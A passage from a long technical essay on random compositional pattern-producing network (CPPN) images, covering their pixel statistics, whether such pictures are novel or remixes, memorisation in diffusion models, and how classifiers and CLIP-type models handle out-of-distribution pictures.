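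Khajehabdollahi and colleagues then calculated the same curves for six sets of photographs. Some of their ten-layer networks closely matched the curves for man-made objects and snow. Photographs of foliage, flowers and animals had curves comparable to those of the noisier CPPN pictures. The match was weaker for photographs of land and water, which had relatively low correlation at short distances and relatively high correlation at long ones, although the networks produced some pictures with similar statistics.

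A matching curve is weak evidence of resemblance. As Khajehabdollahi and colleagues point out, the individual pictures still look very different, and earlier research had found that photographs remain recognisable after these pairwise correlations are removed. A photographed dog looks like a dog mostly because of relations among many pixels at once, which the curve does not measure.

The study was mainly about beauty. Each of 45 people looked through 200 colour and 200 grey pictures and tagged any they found attractive, about 15% in total. Correlations decayed more slowly in the tagged pictures than in the full collection, and the difference was significant at distances up to 97 pixels. Khajehabdollahi and colleagues conclude that people prefer pictures with structure larger than small patches of texture. But when they compared pictures from networks with the same numbers of layers and nodes,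 they found no clear difference between tagged and untagged ones. The overall result could mean that people liked the output of simpler networks, for any of the ways in which it differs. The result also depends on the mix of architectures, as the researchers acknowledge, because a collection with more noisy pictures would have had a different average.

The paper calls CPPNs "an excellent source of unbiased abstract images". That is fair if "unbiased" means that no photographs or human examples went into making them. But the images are biased in the statistical sense, because in the paper's own results the architecture alone largely determined the correlation curve, even though every weight was random.

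### Not every random network prefers simple pictures

In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) tested whether neural networks are inherently biased toward simple functions. They filled networks with random weights and drew each one's output as a greyscale picture of 64 by 64 pixels. They measured each picture's complexity by the average frequency of the waves that make it up, by a similar calculation with polynomials, and by how well it compresses. The three measures largely agreed.

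Networks of ReLU nodes, which pass on positive sums unchanged and replace negative ones with zero, almost always produced simple pictures, whatever their depth or weight scale. This agrees with the theory of Di Lillo and colleagues, in which ReLU networks without random constants have a multiplier of exactly 1, so depth doesn't lengthen their contours. In networks of tanh, Gaussian or sine nodes, however, complexity rose steeply with both depth and weight scale. Adding nodes to a layer had no effect, unlike in the CPPN study, but Teney and colleagues shrank the weights as layers grew.

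They also built a network that favours no frequency in advance. Its random parameters are the strengths and positions of waves of every frequency that the grid can show, and its pictures look like white noise. Shapes therefore come from a sampler that gives low-frequency waves more weight than high-frequency ones, not from using a formula instead of a list of pixels, since this network is a formula too.

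The traditional CPPN node functions, sine and Gaussian, have no fixed preference for simplicity, so a CPPN that uses them draws simple pictures only as long as its weights and depth stay modest. Teney and colleagues add that a single complexity score doesn't capture everything, since different node functions produced visibly different patterns with similar scores.

Random wiring widens the range further. *Navigating Neural Fields with Vision-Language Models* replaces NEAT's gradual growth with Watts-Strogatz graphs, a standard type of random network. Each graph starts as a ring of nodes connected to their nearest neighbours, and some of the connections are then moved to random nodes elsewhere. This leaves many short links and a few long shortcuts, so the coordinates can reach the output by short and long routes, and one picture can combine shallow and deep processing. The method also assigns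 functions to the nodes from a large set.

The paper reports that its graphs produce more diverse pictures than a small layered network does, but that a "nontrivial set" of the graphs produce blank or noisy ones. It doesn't quantify either claim, so the gain in diversity is an impression. The method uses a vision-language model to choose among the results because some are blank or noisy.

### Blank pictures, static, fractals and Perlin noise

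Spatial coherence helps tell CPPN pictures from noise, but a coherent picture may have no visible shapes. A nearly blank picture is as coherent as a picture can be. Correlation ignores contrast, so a slope from one shade of grey to the next scores the same as a slope from black to white. Whether anyone sees a shape can depend on the program's last step, where Teney and colleagues stretch every picture to run from pure black to pure white, turning a faint slope into a strong one. A tester who skips this step will get some blank pictures, and the results should mention if these were thrown away, because that is a form of selection.

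At the other end, the network with $s = 400$ draws static, although it is still a CPPN. If a program draws the same network 2,560 pixels wide instead of 256, smooth shapes appear and the correlation between adjacent pixels rises from 0.01 to 0.95. In pixel noise, that correlation stays at 0 at any size. Coherence therefore depends on both the network and the grid, so a test needs to specify the resolution as well as the weights.

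Some pictures from ten-layer networks seem to have new detail at every magnification, as a true fractal does. Di Lillo and colleagues proved that infinitely wide random networks can have fractal contours if their nodes compute an abrupt step from 0 to 1. An ordinary curve has dimension 1 and a filled area has dimension 2. On a surface, the contours of a step-function network with $L$ layers have dimension $2 - (1/2)^L$, which is 1.5 for one layer, 1.75 for two and 1.88 for three. With smooth functions such as tanh, the contours remain ordinary curves however deep the network is. The fractal-like CPPN pictures would therefore turn smooth under enough magnification, but nobody could tell from the picture once the detail is finer than a pixel.

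Perlin noise, which is widely used in computer graphics to make natural-looking textures, is random and coherent but uses no network. Co, de Maupeou and Muñoz-González (2018) summarise how it works in *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks*. The program lays a coarse grid over the picture and gives each grid point a slope in a random direction. At each pixel it blends the slopes from the four surrounding grid points, using a curve that avoids visible seams. It then adds finer copies of the pattern, each with half the spacing of the last.

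Khajehabdollahi and colleagues observe that a CPPN reverses this order, since it starts from smooth coordinates and adds randomness layer by layer. For a tester, the more important difference is that a CPPN picture can be coherent across its whole width. In Perlin noise, pixels more than a couple of coarse grid cells apart are practically independent, so the picture looks much the same everywhere. In a CPPN picture with mirror symmetry, mirrored pixels match exactly, even at opposite edges. CPPN pictures can therefore have a centre, an axis and an overall layout, as many photographs of single objects do. A curve of correlation against distance barely shows this symmetry, because it averages mirrored pairs with all other pairs the same distance apart.

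### What a test with these pictures can miss

The sine network shows roughly how small a part of image space a CPPN sampler covers. At $s = 5$, 99% of the nodes have weight pairs of length below 15, and only about 70 independent waves in that range fit on the square. About 70 numbers therefore determine almost everything in a grey picture of 65,536 pixels, whereas pixel noise takes one number per pixel.

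Photographs also occupy a small part of the space, but a different one. Baradad, Wulff and colleagues (2021) note in *Learning to See by Looking at Noise* that the strength of the waves in a natural image is roughly inversely proportional to their frequency, so a wave four times as fine is about a quarter as strong. In the sine network, waves of frequency $4s$ are only about 2% as strong as those of frequency $s$, and at $8s$ almost nothing is left. With $s = 5$, the 256-pixel picture has practically no waves shorter than 20 pixels. Raising $s$ adds finer waves but makes the blobs smaller, whereas photographs have large and small structure together. The photographs of land and water, which the CPPNs matched less well, have this pattern. Steeper functions and more layers help because they produce sharp edges, which contain fine waves. Drawing the weights of different nodes at different scales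 would also help.

Other simple procedures produce other kinds of images. The "dead leaves" model covers a canvas with overlapping circles, triangles and rectangles of random sizes, which gives the sharp outlines that smooth CPPNs lack. Baradad and colleagues trained networks on unlabelled pictures from several such procedures, then fitted only a final layer to ImageNet's labels. Accuracy was 20% for dead leaves, 24% for fractals and 38% for pictures from an image generator with random weights, compared with 67.5% for real photographs and 4% for no training beforehand. A mixture of four kinds reached 40%, though it also had four times as many pictures. The comparison didn't include CPPN pictures, but it shows that artificial pictures without objects differ in how useful they are for training.

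Varying the parameters more widely does not always produce more varied results. *Intrinsically Motivated Discovery of Diverse Patterns in Self-Organizing Systems* (2019) describes experiments with Lenia, a continuous relative of the Game of Life. Random CPPNs generated the starting patterns, because filling each cell at random would have given white noise. Choosing all the parameters at random produced the greatest variety of parameters, but less variety in the final patterns than methods that aimed for different outcomes. Lenia's rules transform the CPPN's output into the final pattern, so the result doesn't apply directly to images from CPPNs alone, but the same mismatch is likely wherever many settings produce similar images.

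A test with unselected CPPN pictures at modest weights will therefore tend to miss failures that depend on fine texture, on objects that partly hide one another, or on a small detail against an unrelated background, such as the metal token that identified the hospital in the pneumonia scans. Even a long run of soft blobs without a failure gives almost no evidence about how a model handles fur. Testing at several weight scales and depths, and adding dead leaves and Perlin noise, would cover a wider range of images with little extra effort.

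A search is less limited than random sampling. Teney and colleagues note that networks which almost always draw simple pictures can still represent complex ones, but only with precisely adjusted weights that random sampling is unlikely to find. Mutation and selection can find such weights, as they did for Picbreeder's skull, although a search still begins with the pictures its sampler makes likely.

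## In what sense the pictures are new

A random CPPN can draw a picture that already exists. A Gaussian of the distance $d$, followed by a steep sigmoid, gives a sharp-edged disc. If the colour weights happen to make the disc red and the background white, the result is the flag of Japan, although the sampler had no access to flags or to any other image. Calling a CPPN picture "new" can therefore mean different things:

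- It is new in origin if nobody used an existing image to make it.
- It is new in appearance if no existing image closely resembles it.
- It is new in kind if it shows a kind of thing that nobody has seen before.

Drawing a CPPN's parameters at random guarantees only that the picture is new in origin. Many random CPPN pictures are nearly blank or contain a single smooth gradient, and the web has many similar images. Kumar and colleagues describe the vast majority of possible CPPN pictures as "uninterpretable blobs", and after a few hundred blobs, another one is hardly a new kind of picture.

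Whether a picture counts as new in appearance also depends on how one measures resemblance. For example, two pictures of static with pixel brightness drawn uniformly from 0 to 1 typically differ by 0.41 per pixel (root mean square), while each differs from a plain mid-grey picture by only 0.29. By this measure, pictures of static are far from one another, though a person would see almost no difference between them. The feature-based measure that Dean and Cheney used is closer to human judgement, but it depends on what its vision network learned from its training images.

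### The argument that CPPN pictures are not remixes

In the March 2026 thread about Jackson Dean's work at the University of Vermont, ngaylinn wrote that the CPPN pictures are "novel, not remixes of stolen data". Written out, the argument runs:

1. Common image generators sample from a distribution that they learned from existing images.
2. A picture sampled from such a distribution is a remix of those images.
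3. A CPPN picture comes from random parameters, without any learned distribution of images.
4. Therefore the CPPN picture is not a remix, and it is novel.

The third premise is true of an unselected picture, which is not a remix in any ordinary sense. But as the flag shows, the picture is novel only in origin. The argument also assumes that a remix cannot be novel, and research on diffusion models gives good reason to doubt that.

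In Dean's project, however, a vision-language model selects most of the pictures. Another participant, FishFace, objected that the vision model has a training set too, and must contain "a hell of a lot of information about images". ngaylinn agreed but said that Dean's project uses this information differently from a diffusion model, because the vision model gives only "hot / cold feedback" to an evolutionary search. Nobody supplies a prompt either, since the descriptions come from the model's reactions to random pictures.

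### How much a selector can pass on

Feedback conveys little information in a short search. Choosing one parent from 15 pictures conveys at most $\log_2 15 \approx 3.9$ bits, so twenty generations of choices convey at most 78 bits. Everything else in the final picture comes from the sampler and the random mutations. Storing a grey picture of 256 by 256 pixels directly takes 524,288 bits, so 78 bits are far too few to convey the details of a photograph. But they are more than enough to convey a subject, since 11 bits can identify one of 1,824 object names.

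A long automated search can receive much more information through feedback. In a run of two million pictures, a yes-or-no answer for each could in principle convey two million bits, though far fewer in practice because most of the answers are "no". A search can even reproduce an image from feedback alone if the feedback measures resemblance to that image. Woolley and Stanley's search received only a similarity score, and it still reproduced the simplest of their targets in most runs. Dean's pictures are not copies, mainly because the model scores how well a picture fits a description, and very different pictures can fit the same description.

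Earle and colleagues provide some measurements of a selector's influence. They used the same kind of CPPNs and the same mutations throughout, and compared the collections that resulted from different ways of choosing:

| Who chose | Fit to known objects | Variety of appearance | Variety of captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (random choice) | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 |
| A vision-language model | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 |
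| The same model with 1,000 personality prompts | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 |
| People on Picbreeder | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 |

The first measure is how well the best picture in the collection fits each of the 1,824 object names. The other two measure how widely the pictures, or a model's one-sentence captions of them, spread out in a space of learned features. Selection by a model increased recognisability almost as much as selection by people did, but it hardly increased variety. Part of the gain in recognisability may come from the prompt, which told the models to evolve images that resemble familiar real-world objects, although they had no fixed target.

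The caption measure comes closest to measuring whether the pictures are new in kind, but its highest score is misleading. In the collections made with 1,000 personality prompts, 10–20% of the pictures were busy patterns that people could not interpret. Earle and colleagues suspect that these patterns work like adversarial attacks on the model. If so, the captions can vary widely even though the pictures show nothing in particular.

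The models also differed in which images they selected. Gemini 3 Pro often chose mushroom-like forms, while Gemini 2.5 Pro produced many variations on foxes and fishbones. When Gemini 2.5 Pro's context included its previous ten turns, it filled collections with nearly photorealistic soda cans viewed from above, which were almost absent at other settings. Since the CPPNs were the same, these differences come from the models selecting the images. The soda cans show that the selections depend on a model's context as well as its training.

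The training data therefore influences selected pictures through the subjects a model recognises and the visual features it associates with them. These results give no evidence that the pictures copy the layout of any particular training photograph. A picture evolved this way is not a collage of existing images, but its origin isn't entirely new either, because building its selector required millions of them. The complaint about "stolen" data is a separate matter. If it is wrong to train on people's images without permission, it is still wrong when the model only gives feedback.

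### Copies and patchworks in diffusion models

The second premise, that generated pictures are remixes, is harder to assess because "remix" could mean several things. The simplest is an exact copy. Kamb and Ganguli (2024) explain in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* that a diffusion model would produce only exact copies of its training images if it achieved its training objective perfectly.

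Training starts by shrinking each training image $\varphi_i$ by a factor $a$ and adding noise of variance $v$. The model learns to undo this. Given a noisy picture $\phi$, the ideal model weights each training image by the probability that $\phi$ came from it:

$$W_i = \frac{e^{-\lVert \phi - a\varphi_i \rVert^2 / 2v}}{\sum_j e^{-\lVert \phi - a\varphi_j \rVert^2 / 2v}}$$

It then moves $\phi$ towards the shrunken training images in proportion to these weights, reduces $v$ and repeats. Suppose two training images are at squared distances of 10 and 12 from $\phi$. At $v = 0.9$ the nearer one has a weight of 75%, and at $v = 0.1$ the same distances would give it a weight of 99.995%. Moving towards the nearer image also increases its weight, so the process ends on an exact copy of one training image.

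Real models usually fall short of this ideal, and Kamb and Ganguli worked out what convolutional models do instead. A convolutional network computes each pixel's change from a small surrounding patch, and applies the same rule at every position. Under these two restrictions, the best a model can do is compare each patch of the noisy picture with every patch of every training image. In the finished picture, each pixel has the colour at the centre of the training patch that its surroundings resemble most. Distant parts of the picture can come from different training images, which makes the picture a patchwork.

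Their simplest example has only two training images, one all black and one all white. With patches of 3 by 3 pixels, the rule allows any black-and-white picture in which every pixel matches the majority colour of its patch. Vertical stripes at least two pixels wide meet this condition. On a grid 32 pixels wide whose left and right edges join up, such stripes alone give about 4.9 million allowed pictures. Every pixel in these pictures comes from a training image, so they are literally remixes, but neither training image contains a stripe or even an edge. The striped pictures therefore look new and are arguably new in kind.

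The theory also predicts the images trained networks produce. Kamb and Ganguli started their formula and a trained network from the same noise and compared the results pixel by pixel. On four collections of small images, the median $r^2$ was about 0.9 or higher, where 1 is a perfect match. The formula also reproduced errors such as trousers with three legs, which arise because late in the process each pixel depends on a patch less than about five pixels wide. For a network with attention layers, which connect distant parts of a picture, the median fell to 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the formula that only copies. The larger image generators in common use have these layers, so the patchwork account only partly describes them. *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (2026) extends the approach to models that work with discrete symbols, but also leaves attention for future work.

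Levine and Weiss (2026), in *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, object that small patches cannot be the whole explanation. They trained variants of one network on the same 1,000 photographs of faces:

| Variant of the network | Pictures it produced |
|---|---|
| Standard, with three downsampling steps | Fairly realistic faces, identical to no training image |
| Four downsampling steps | Mostly copies of training images |
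| Two downsampling steps | Highly distorted faces |
| Fewer channels | Blurred faces |
| Different treatment of the picture's edges | Faces whose parts ignore their position |

The number of downsampling steps changes how much of the picture each pixel depends on, as expected from the patch theory. But the last two variants had the same patch size as the standard one and still gave very different results. So a generator's architecture, as well as its data, determines whether it copies, recombines or does something else.

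Copying also happens in practice. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) describes an earlier experiment with 16 models, each trained on a random half of CIFAR-10, a collection with 50,000 small training photographs. Among about 1.05 million generated images, the researchers found copies of 1,280 of the training photographs (2.6%). Researchers also searched for copies in the output of Stable Diffusion, a widely used text-to-image model, using as prompts the captions of images that appeared many times in its training set. According to the survey *Responsible Diffusion* (2025), they generated 500 images per prompt and looked for groups of near-identical results. Copying increased with the number of duplicates in the training data, and removing duplicates reduced it. The researchers chose prompts likely to produce copies, so their results don't measure how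 often ordinary prompts produce them.

### Generated pictures that are not copies

The best evidence that generators do more than copy comes from training two models on sets of images that don't overlap. In *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* (2025), each model learned from 2,048 photographs of faces. Early in training, the two models turned the same noise into nearly identical faces. With enough further training, they began to reproduce their own training images.

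Those early faces can't be copies, because the two models generated the same face without sharing any training photographs. They are unlikely to be patchworks either, unless the pieces were small and generic enough to appear in both training sets. The models had only the general statistics of face photographs in common.

More data has a similar effect. In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (2023), models trained on 100 photographs of bedrooms produced combinations of patches from those photographs. With 100,000 photographs, the model removed noise almost equally well from training images and new images. *Diffusion models under low-noise regime* (2025) found the same transition with another type of diffusion model and photographs of faces. In *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, Marion and Wu (2026)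 list limited capacity, the training procedure and the architecture as proposed explanations, and conclude that it remains unclear how these interact.

The second premise is therefore true of some generated pictures and misleading about others. "Remix" is a loose word for the faces that both models produced, because replacing every training photograph barely changed them. Unlike an unselected CPPN picture, though, those faces still depend heavily on the training distribution as a whole. Generators of this kind mostly produce what *Creativity in AI as Emergence from Domain-Limited Generative Models* (2026) describes as outputs that are new relative to specific examples but consistent with the regularities of their domain.

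### CPPNs that use existing images

ngaylinn's third premise refers to random parameters, and the argument fails without them. Dean and Cheney evolved CPPNs to match a picture of a sunrise, and Tesfaldet and colleagues trained theirs to reproduce photographs of textures. The more successful such a CPPN is, the less new its picture is in any sense.

A picture may not show whether it was copied from an existing one. People bred a picture of a skull on Picbreeder, and Kumar and colleagues later used gradient descent to train a network to reproduce it. The two pictures look the same, but the networks behind them differ. Changing single weights in the original network gave orderly variations, such as a wider mouth, while changing them in the copy produced meaningless distortions. A tester who has only the pictures would need a record of how they were made to tell which is the copy.

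A CPPN can also learn a collection of images. Metz and Gulrajani, in *Compositional Pattern Producing GAN*, gave a CPPN a list of random numbers as an extra input, so that one network could draw many pictures. They trained it on photographs from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, against a second network that learned to tell its pictures from the photographs. A new list of random numbers gives a new picture, but the weights are learned from photographs, so this is a learned image generator like those in the first premise.

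The pictures from Metz and Gulrajani's network took their broad layout from the training photographs and the character of their fine detail from the choice of node functions. Metz and Gulrajani trained some versions of the network on photographs 32 pixels wide and then used them to draw pictures 128 pixels wide. Versions with different node functions produced similar pictures at the training size, but at the larger size sine waves gave smooth detail and square waves gave hard edges.

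The pictures on Picbreeder are another awkward case. The computation used no photographs, but the people who chose the parent pictures had seen faces and cars. If selection by a trained vision model makes a picture a remix, it is hard to see why selection by a person would not. Most Picbreeder pictures also aren't strictly new in origin, because users branched them from pictures that others had published. They could still end up looking very different from their source. Earle and colleagues traced one car back through published pictures of a frog, an eye and a face.

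### Selection without a trained model

Elmoznino, Kasetty and colleagues (2026), in *Defining and Generating Compositional Structure*, showed that an automated search can favour interesting pictures without using any other images. Their reward measures how much structure appears only when the parts of a picture are considered together. For a picture split into two halves, $L$ and $R$, the definition amounts to

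$$\text{score} = K(M_{LR} \mid M_L, M_R)$$

Here $M_{LR}$ is the model in the shortest two-part description of the whole picture, where one part is a model and the other gives the details the model leaves out. $M_L$ and $M_R$ are the corresponding models of the halves, and $K$ is the length of the shortest program that produces $M_{LR}$ when given $M_L$ and $M_R$. Suppose each half of a picture contains one copy of the same complicated motif. Defining the motif for reuse would not shorten the description of either half, but it would shorten the description of the whole, which can define the motif once and use it twice. The score is close to zero if the halves are unrelated, or if the second half only continues a pattern established in the first.

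No program can compute $K$ exactly, so Elmoznino and colleagues approximated it. They repeatedly divided each picture of 64 by 64 pixels into quarters, down to patches of 8 by 8. They fitted a small network to each of the 85 patches (counting the whole picture) to predict colours from coordinates. At each level, they further trained the networks for four neighbouring patches to match the network for the combined patch. The score increases with how much the networks had to learn in this further training.

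Every network for a patch starts from random weights and learns only from the picture being scored, so the reward uses no pretrained model and no information from other images. Elmoznino and colleagues replaced Picbreeder's human users with this reward and evolved 200 CPPNs for 600 generations in each of three runs. The resulting pictures had repeated motifs and consistent colours. When they rewarded the total amount of structure instead, the pictures tended to be many unrelated bands of colour.

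The pictures are both selected and new in origin, a combination that neither Picbreeder nor a search guided by a pretrained vision model can offer. The evidence that they have the intended structure is weaker. It comes from three runs, some statistics of the evolved networks and a selection of examples, and the researchers acknowledge that it is hard to show objectively that the pictures contain a visual hierarchy. The scoring networks also resemble CPPNs, so the reward favours patterns that such networks fit easily. It is also doubtful that the pictures are new in kind, since Elmoznino and colleagues compare them to abstract art.

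### Published pictures in later training sets

A picture that was new when someone made it may be in the training data of a model trained years later. Earle and colleagues worked with 9,758 published Picbreeder pictures, which were on a public website until around 2016, and researchers have reprinted the best-known ones in their papers. Companies that collect training images from the web could easily have collected some of them. All 9,758 would make up only about one in 100,000 images in a collection of a billion, but the number of copies of each picture matters more than their overall share. If repetition makes vision models memorize images as it does diffusion models, the often-reprinted skull is among the pictures a model is most likely to have memorized.

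This complicates one of Earle and colleagues' own results. A search guided by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite produced a skull that resembles the one people bred on Picbreeder. CPPNs may make skulls easy for a search to find, or the model may have recognised a picture from its training data. The prompt even mentioned CPPNs. Repeating the search with a model whose training data excludes Picbreeder would help separate these explanations.

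Captions in the training data could also affect a model's answers. One participant in the thread, kevinrns, warned that companies collect the text descriptions people attach to images on the social network Mastodon, and urged people to write misleading ones. ngaylinn objected that people who can't see the images rely on those descriptions. If a CPPN picture entered a training set with a false description, a model could learn to give a strange answer, and a tester might wrongly attribute that answer to the picture being unfamiliar.

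Testers can avoid most of this by generating new pictures after a model's training cutoff and keeping the random seeds private until the test is over. Where the training set is public, they can also search it for close matches. New seeds rule out copies of the test pictures, but the model may still have learned the style from other pictures. A model trained on thousands of CPPN pictures might correctly call a new one "computer-generated abstract art".

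## What lies outside a training distribution and what a sensible answer there would be

A picture that nobody has seen before can still be ordinary for a model that trained on thousands like it. Researchers call a picture out of distribution if it falls outside the training distribution, but they mean different things by "outside". Suppose a CPPN sampler happens to draw the picture worked out by hand earlier, a column of three soft grey blobs, and nobody has selected it. For an ImageNet classifier, the common definitions give these results:

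| Meaning of "out of distribution" | What it requires | The grey blobs |
|---|---|---|
| Low density | The training distribution has a low probability density at this picture | Doubtful, because smooth pictures can have a high density |
| Outside the support | The process that collected the training images could never have produced it | Probably not, though it would be very rare |
| Far in feature space | The network's features for it are far from those of the training images | Depends on the network and the measure of distance |
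| No known class | It shows nothing on the label list | Yes |

### Why the definitions disagree

Density can be a misleading test of whether an image belongs to a distribution, because the image with the highest density may almost never occur. Suppose a program draws each pixel of a 256-by-256 picture from a normal distribution centred on mid-grey. Plain grey has the highest density, because every pixel is at its most likely value, but the program will practically never draw it. Nearly all its pictures are about 256 standard deviations from plain grey (the square root of the number of pixels, 65,536). Similarly, in *The Signal in the Noise* (2026), models that estimate the density of photographs gave the highest likelihoods to simple images with constant backgrounds, so blobs from a compositional pattern-producing network might well score higher than a typical photograph.

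*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that density under the training distribution also doesn't account for where else a picture could have come from. In the paper's simplest example, the training data follow a normal distribution with mean 0, another source has mean 2, and both have standard deviation 1. The values −2 and 2 have the same density under the training distribution. Under the other source, the density at 2 is 7.4 times as high as under the training distribution, while the density at −2 is about 400 times lower. For the blobs, the other source is a CPPN sampler that produces such pictures all the time, so comparing the two densities favors the CPPN as the source even if the blobs have high density under the training distribution.

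It is hard to establish from examples whether a picture is outside the support. If none of ImageNet's 1.3 million training images looks like the blobs, the true share of such images is probably below 2.3 in a million, but it needn't be zero. People checked that the images showed the right objects, and they made mistakes. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) reviewed 2,597 ImageNet validation images that earlier annotators had been unable to assign to any of the 1,000 classes. They confirmed that 655 show something outside the list, such as a fish called a Denison barb that ImageNet labels an electric ray. These images came through the same collection process as the others, so they are inside the support even though they belong to none of the 1,000 classes.

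Distance in feature space depends on how one measures it. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

$$d(x) = \min_c\, (\phi(x) - \mu_c)^\top\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (\phi(x) - \mu_c)$$

Here $\phi(x)$ is the list of features from which the network computes its scores, $\mu_c$ is the average of that list over the training images of class $c$, and $\Sigma$ describes how features vary within classes. Dividing by $\Sigma$ makes a deviation count for less in directions where the training images vary a lot. Müller and Hein (2025) found in *Mahalanobis++* that pictures with little variation in colour often produce small feature values, and that in many networks small values lead to a small distance. A plain black picture can therefore count as close to the training images. Rescaling every feature list to the same Euclidean length largely removes this effect, so the same blobs could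 be close to the training images without rescaling but far from them with it.

Class membership gives the clearest definition of what lies outside a training distribution. Bitterwolf and colleagues count an image as out of distribution if it contains none of the known classes, even in the background, and the blobs meet this condition. Not every CPPN picture does, because ImageNet's classes include bubbles, honeycombs, spider webs and spirals, and a random network that draws a spiral has arguably drawn a known class. This definition is the most useful one for a classifier because it determines whether any of the available answers is correct. It doesn't help with a model that writes its answers freely, since such a model can answer either "abstract pattern" or "dog".

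### Models trained on the web

An abstract picture gets into ImageNet only by mistake or because it happens to match a label. Collections scraped from the web have no such filter, and the web is full of abstract paintings, fabric prints, wallpaper and photographs of textures. If only one image in 10,000 is an abstract digital picture, a training set of 400 million images contains 40,000 of them, about 30 times the size of a typical ImageNet class. CPPN pictures may be rare in such a collection, but the claim that they are out of distribution for a current model needs evidence.

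*LAION-C* faced the same problem with distorted photographs. Li and colleagues gave three kinds of evidence that its distortions are further from the web collection LAION than the older ones in ImageNet-C are. They searched LAION for the names of the ImageNet-C distortions and easily found similar images. Models did much worse on the new distortions. The Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the average and spread of the features in two sets of images, was about 70 between LAION and LAION-C and about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C.

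The poor accuracy is the weakest of these, because the researchers had adjusted the distortions until people or a vision model did no better than chance at the highest level. A picture in a familiar style can still be hard if the distortion destroyed the information in it. Accuracy can't be measured for CPPN pictures, because they have no correct label. The search and the FID would both work on them, although an FID describes a whole set of pictures and depends on what the network that computes the features has learned.

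Web-trained models seem to owe much of their success on older tests to their familiarity with unusual styles. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (Son, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment that retrained CLIP on only natural images. Its accuracy on standard tests of unfamiliar images fell to about that of models trained on ImageNet alone.

Son and colleagues also found that, for a model that relates images to text, it matters how unfamiliar the class names are as well as the images. They trained CLIP further on ImageNet and measured how its accuracy changed on 33 other datasets. The change barely correlated with how unfamiliar the images were (−0.10), but correlated more strongly with how unfamiliar the class names were (−0.61), and most strongly with the average of the two scores (−0.76). A CPPN picture may likewise be easy for such a model when "abstract pattern" is among the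 candidate names, and difficult when all the candidates are objects.

### Low confidence, abstention or a caption

An ImageNet classifier has no correct label for the grey blobs, so the most sensible output is low confidence in every label. If the confidence were spread evenly, each of the 1,000 labels would get 0.1%. Most software reports the top label anyway, so "jellyfish" might appear with a confidence of 0.5% or 99%. The label is only a forced guess at 0.5%, but at 99% it is a confident error that would mislead anyone who relied on the number. If a gallery prints odd labels without their confidences, readers can't tell forced guesses from confident errors.

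Most users want to know whether there is a starfish in the picture, and 99% is the wrong answer to that question. The figure is partly defensible because the confidences are calculated on the assumption that one of the listed labels is right. If an orange, five-pointed CPPN shape looks far more like a starfish than like anything else on the list, 99% is reasonable under that assumption.

A classifier with a fixed label list can't abstain unless someone adds a rule, because softmax makes the confidences across its labels add up to 100% for every image. The simplest rule rejects any image whose highest confidence is below a threshold. Researchers usually set the threshold so that 95% of familiar images pass and the other 5% are wrongly rejected. For two classifiers that Bitterwolf and colleagues compared, that threshold was 38%. After a rejection, a system might ask a person, switch to a safe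 state or give no answer. Rozumnyi and colleagues point out that neither leading classifiers nor CLIP-type models come with a rule for rejecting images.

Low confidence can also mean that an image fits several labels, which makes the rule unreliable. A photograph of a desk may show several objects on the list, and a classifier can sensibly divide its confidence among them. Li, Lu and colleagues compared familiar photographs that fit several labels with photographs of unlisted objects. Scores based on the classifier's uncertainty ranked the familiar photograph as more familiar only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

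For a CLIP-type model, the tester can supply the missing answer by adding names to the candidates. Let $a(x,t) = e^{\text{sim}(x,t)/0.01}$, where sim is the model's similarity score for picture $x$ and text $t$. A method called NegLabel computes the share of the total that falls on the known names $t_c$ when the list also contains extra names $\hat t_m$:

$$s(x) = \frac{\sum_c a(x, t_c)}{\sum_c a(x, t_c) + \sum_m a(x, \hat t_m)}$$

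Suppose the blobs have a similarity of 0.25 with "jellyfish" and 0.15 with each of 999 other object names. If the tester lists only these 1,000 names, "jellyfish" gets 96% of the total probability. If the tester adds "abstract pattern" and its similarity is 0.28, all 1,000 object names together get only 5%. The model processes the picture the same way in both cases, so the confident error is partly due to the tester's list.

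The choice of names also makes a large difference in practice. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested eight models of this type on their 655 images. With only the ImageNet names, the best rule for each model accepted an average of 78% of the images as familiar. A language model then generated about 19,600 names of close relatives of the ImageNet classes, and adding these reduced the average to 59%. When the correct names for the 655 images were added, it was 14%. The models' features could therefore separate most of the images given the right words, but a real user wouldn't know those words in advance.

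A model that writes captions can most easily give a sensible answer, because it can describe a picture without naming an object. "An abstract pattern of three blurred grey shapes" may be true of the picture, and "it looks a little like a row of clouds" a fair comparison, while "a photograph of three jellyfish" is a confident error. Calling every CPPN picture "an abstract pattern" is safe but tells us little about what the model detected in each one, so a good caption should also mention something specific to the picture. The wording of the question also matters, since "What animal is this?" pushes the model to guess, as a fixed label list does.

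### Why confidence can be high far from the data

Nguyen and colleagues attribute a classifier's confident errors to what it learns. It learns $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of each label given the picture, but not $p(x)$, the probability of the picture itself. The classifier divides the whole space of possible pictures among the labels, and the region it assigns to "starfish" may be far larger than the part that photographs of starfish occupy. A picture deep inside this region gets high confidence even if it is far from any real photograph.

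This can happen without any mistake in the learning. Take two equally common classes on a line, A centred on −1 and B centred on 1, each with a standard deviation of 1. The correct probability of A is

$$p(A \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid A)}{p(x \mid A) + p(x \mid B)} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{2x}}$$

The confidence in class A is 88% at the centre of A and 99.9999998% at $x = -10$, although the density of A there is less than $10^{-17}$ of its peak. Such a point is almost impossible under either class, but it is much less likely under B, and the confidence depends only on the ratio of the two densities.

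Nguyen and colleagues suggested that a model of $p(x)$, the probability density of images, could help, because one could discount the classifier's confidence wherever $p(x)$ was low. No such model worked at the scale of ImageNet when they wrote. Better ones exist now, but they give high likelihoods to simple images, which would weaken the remedy for the smooth pictures that CPPNs tend to produce.

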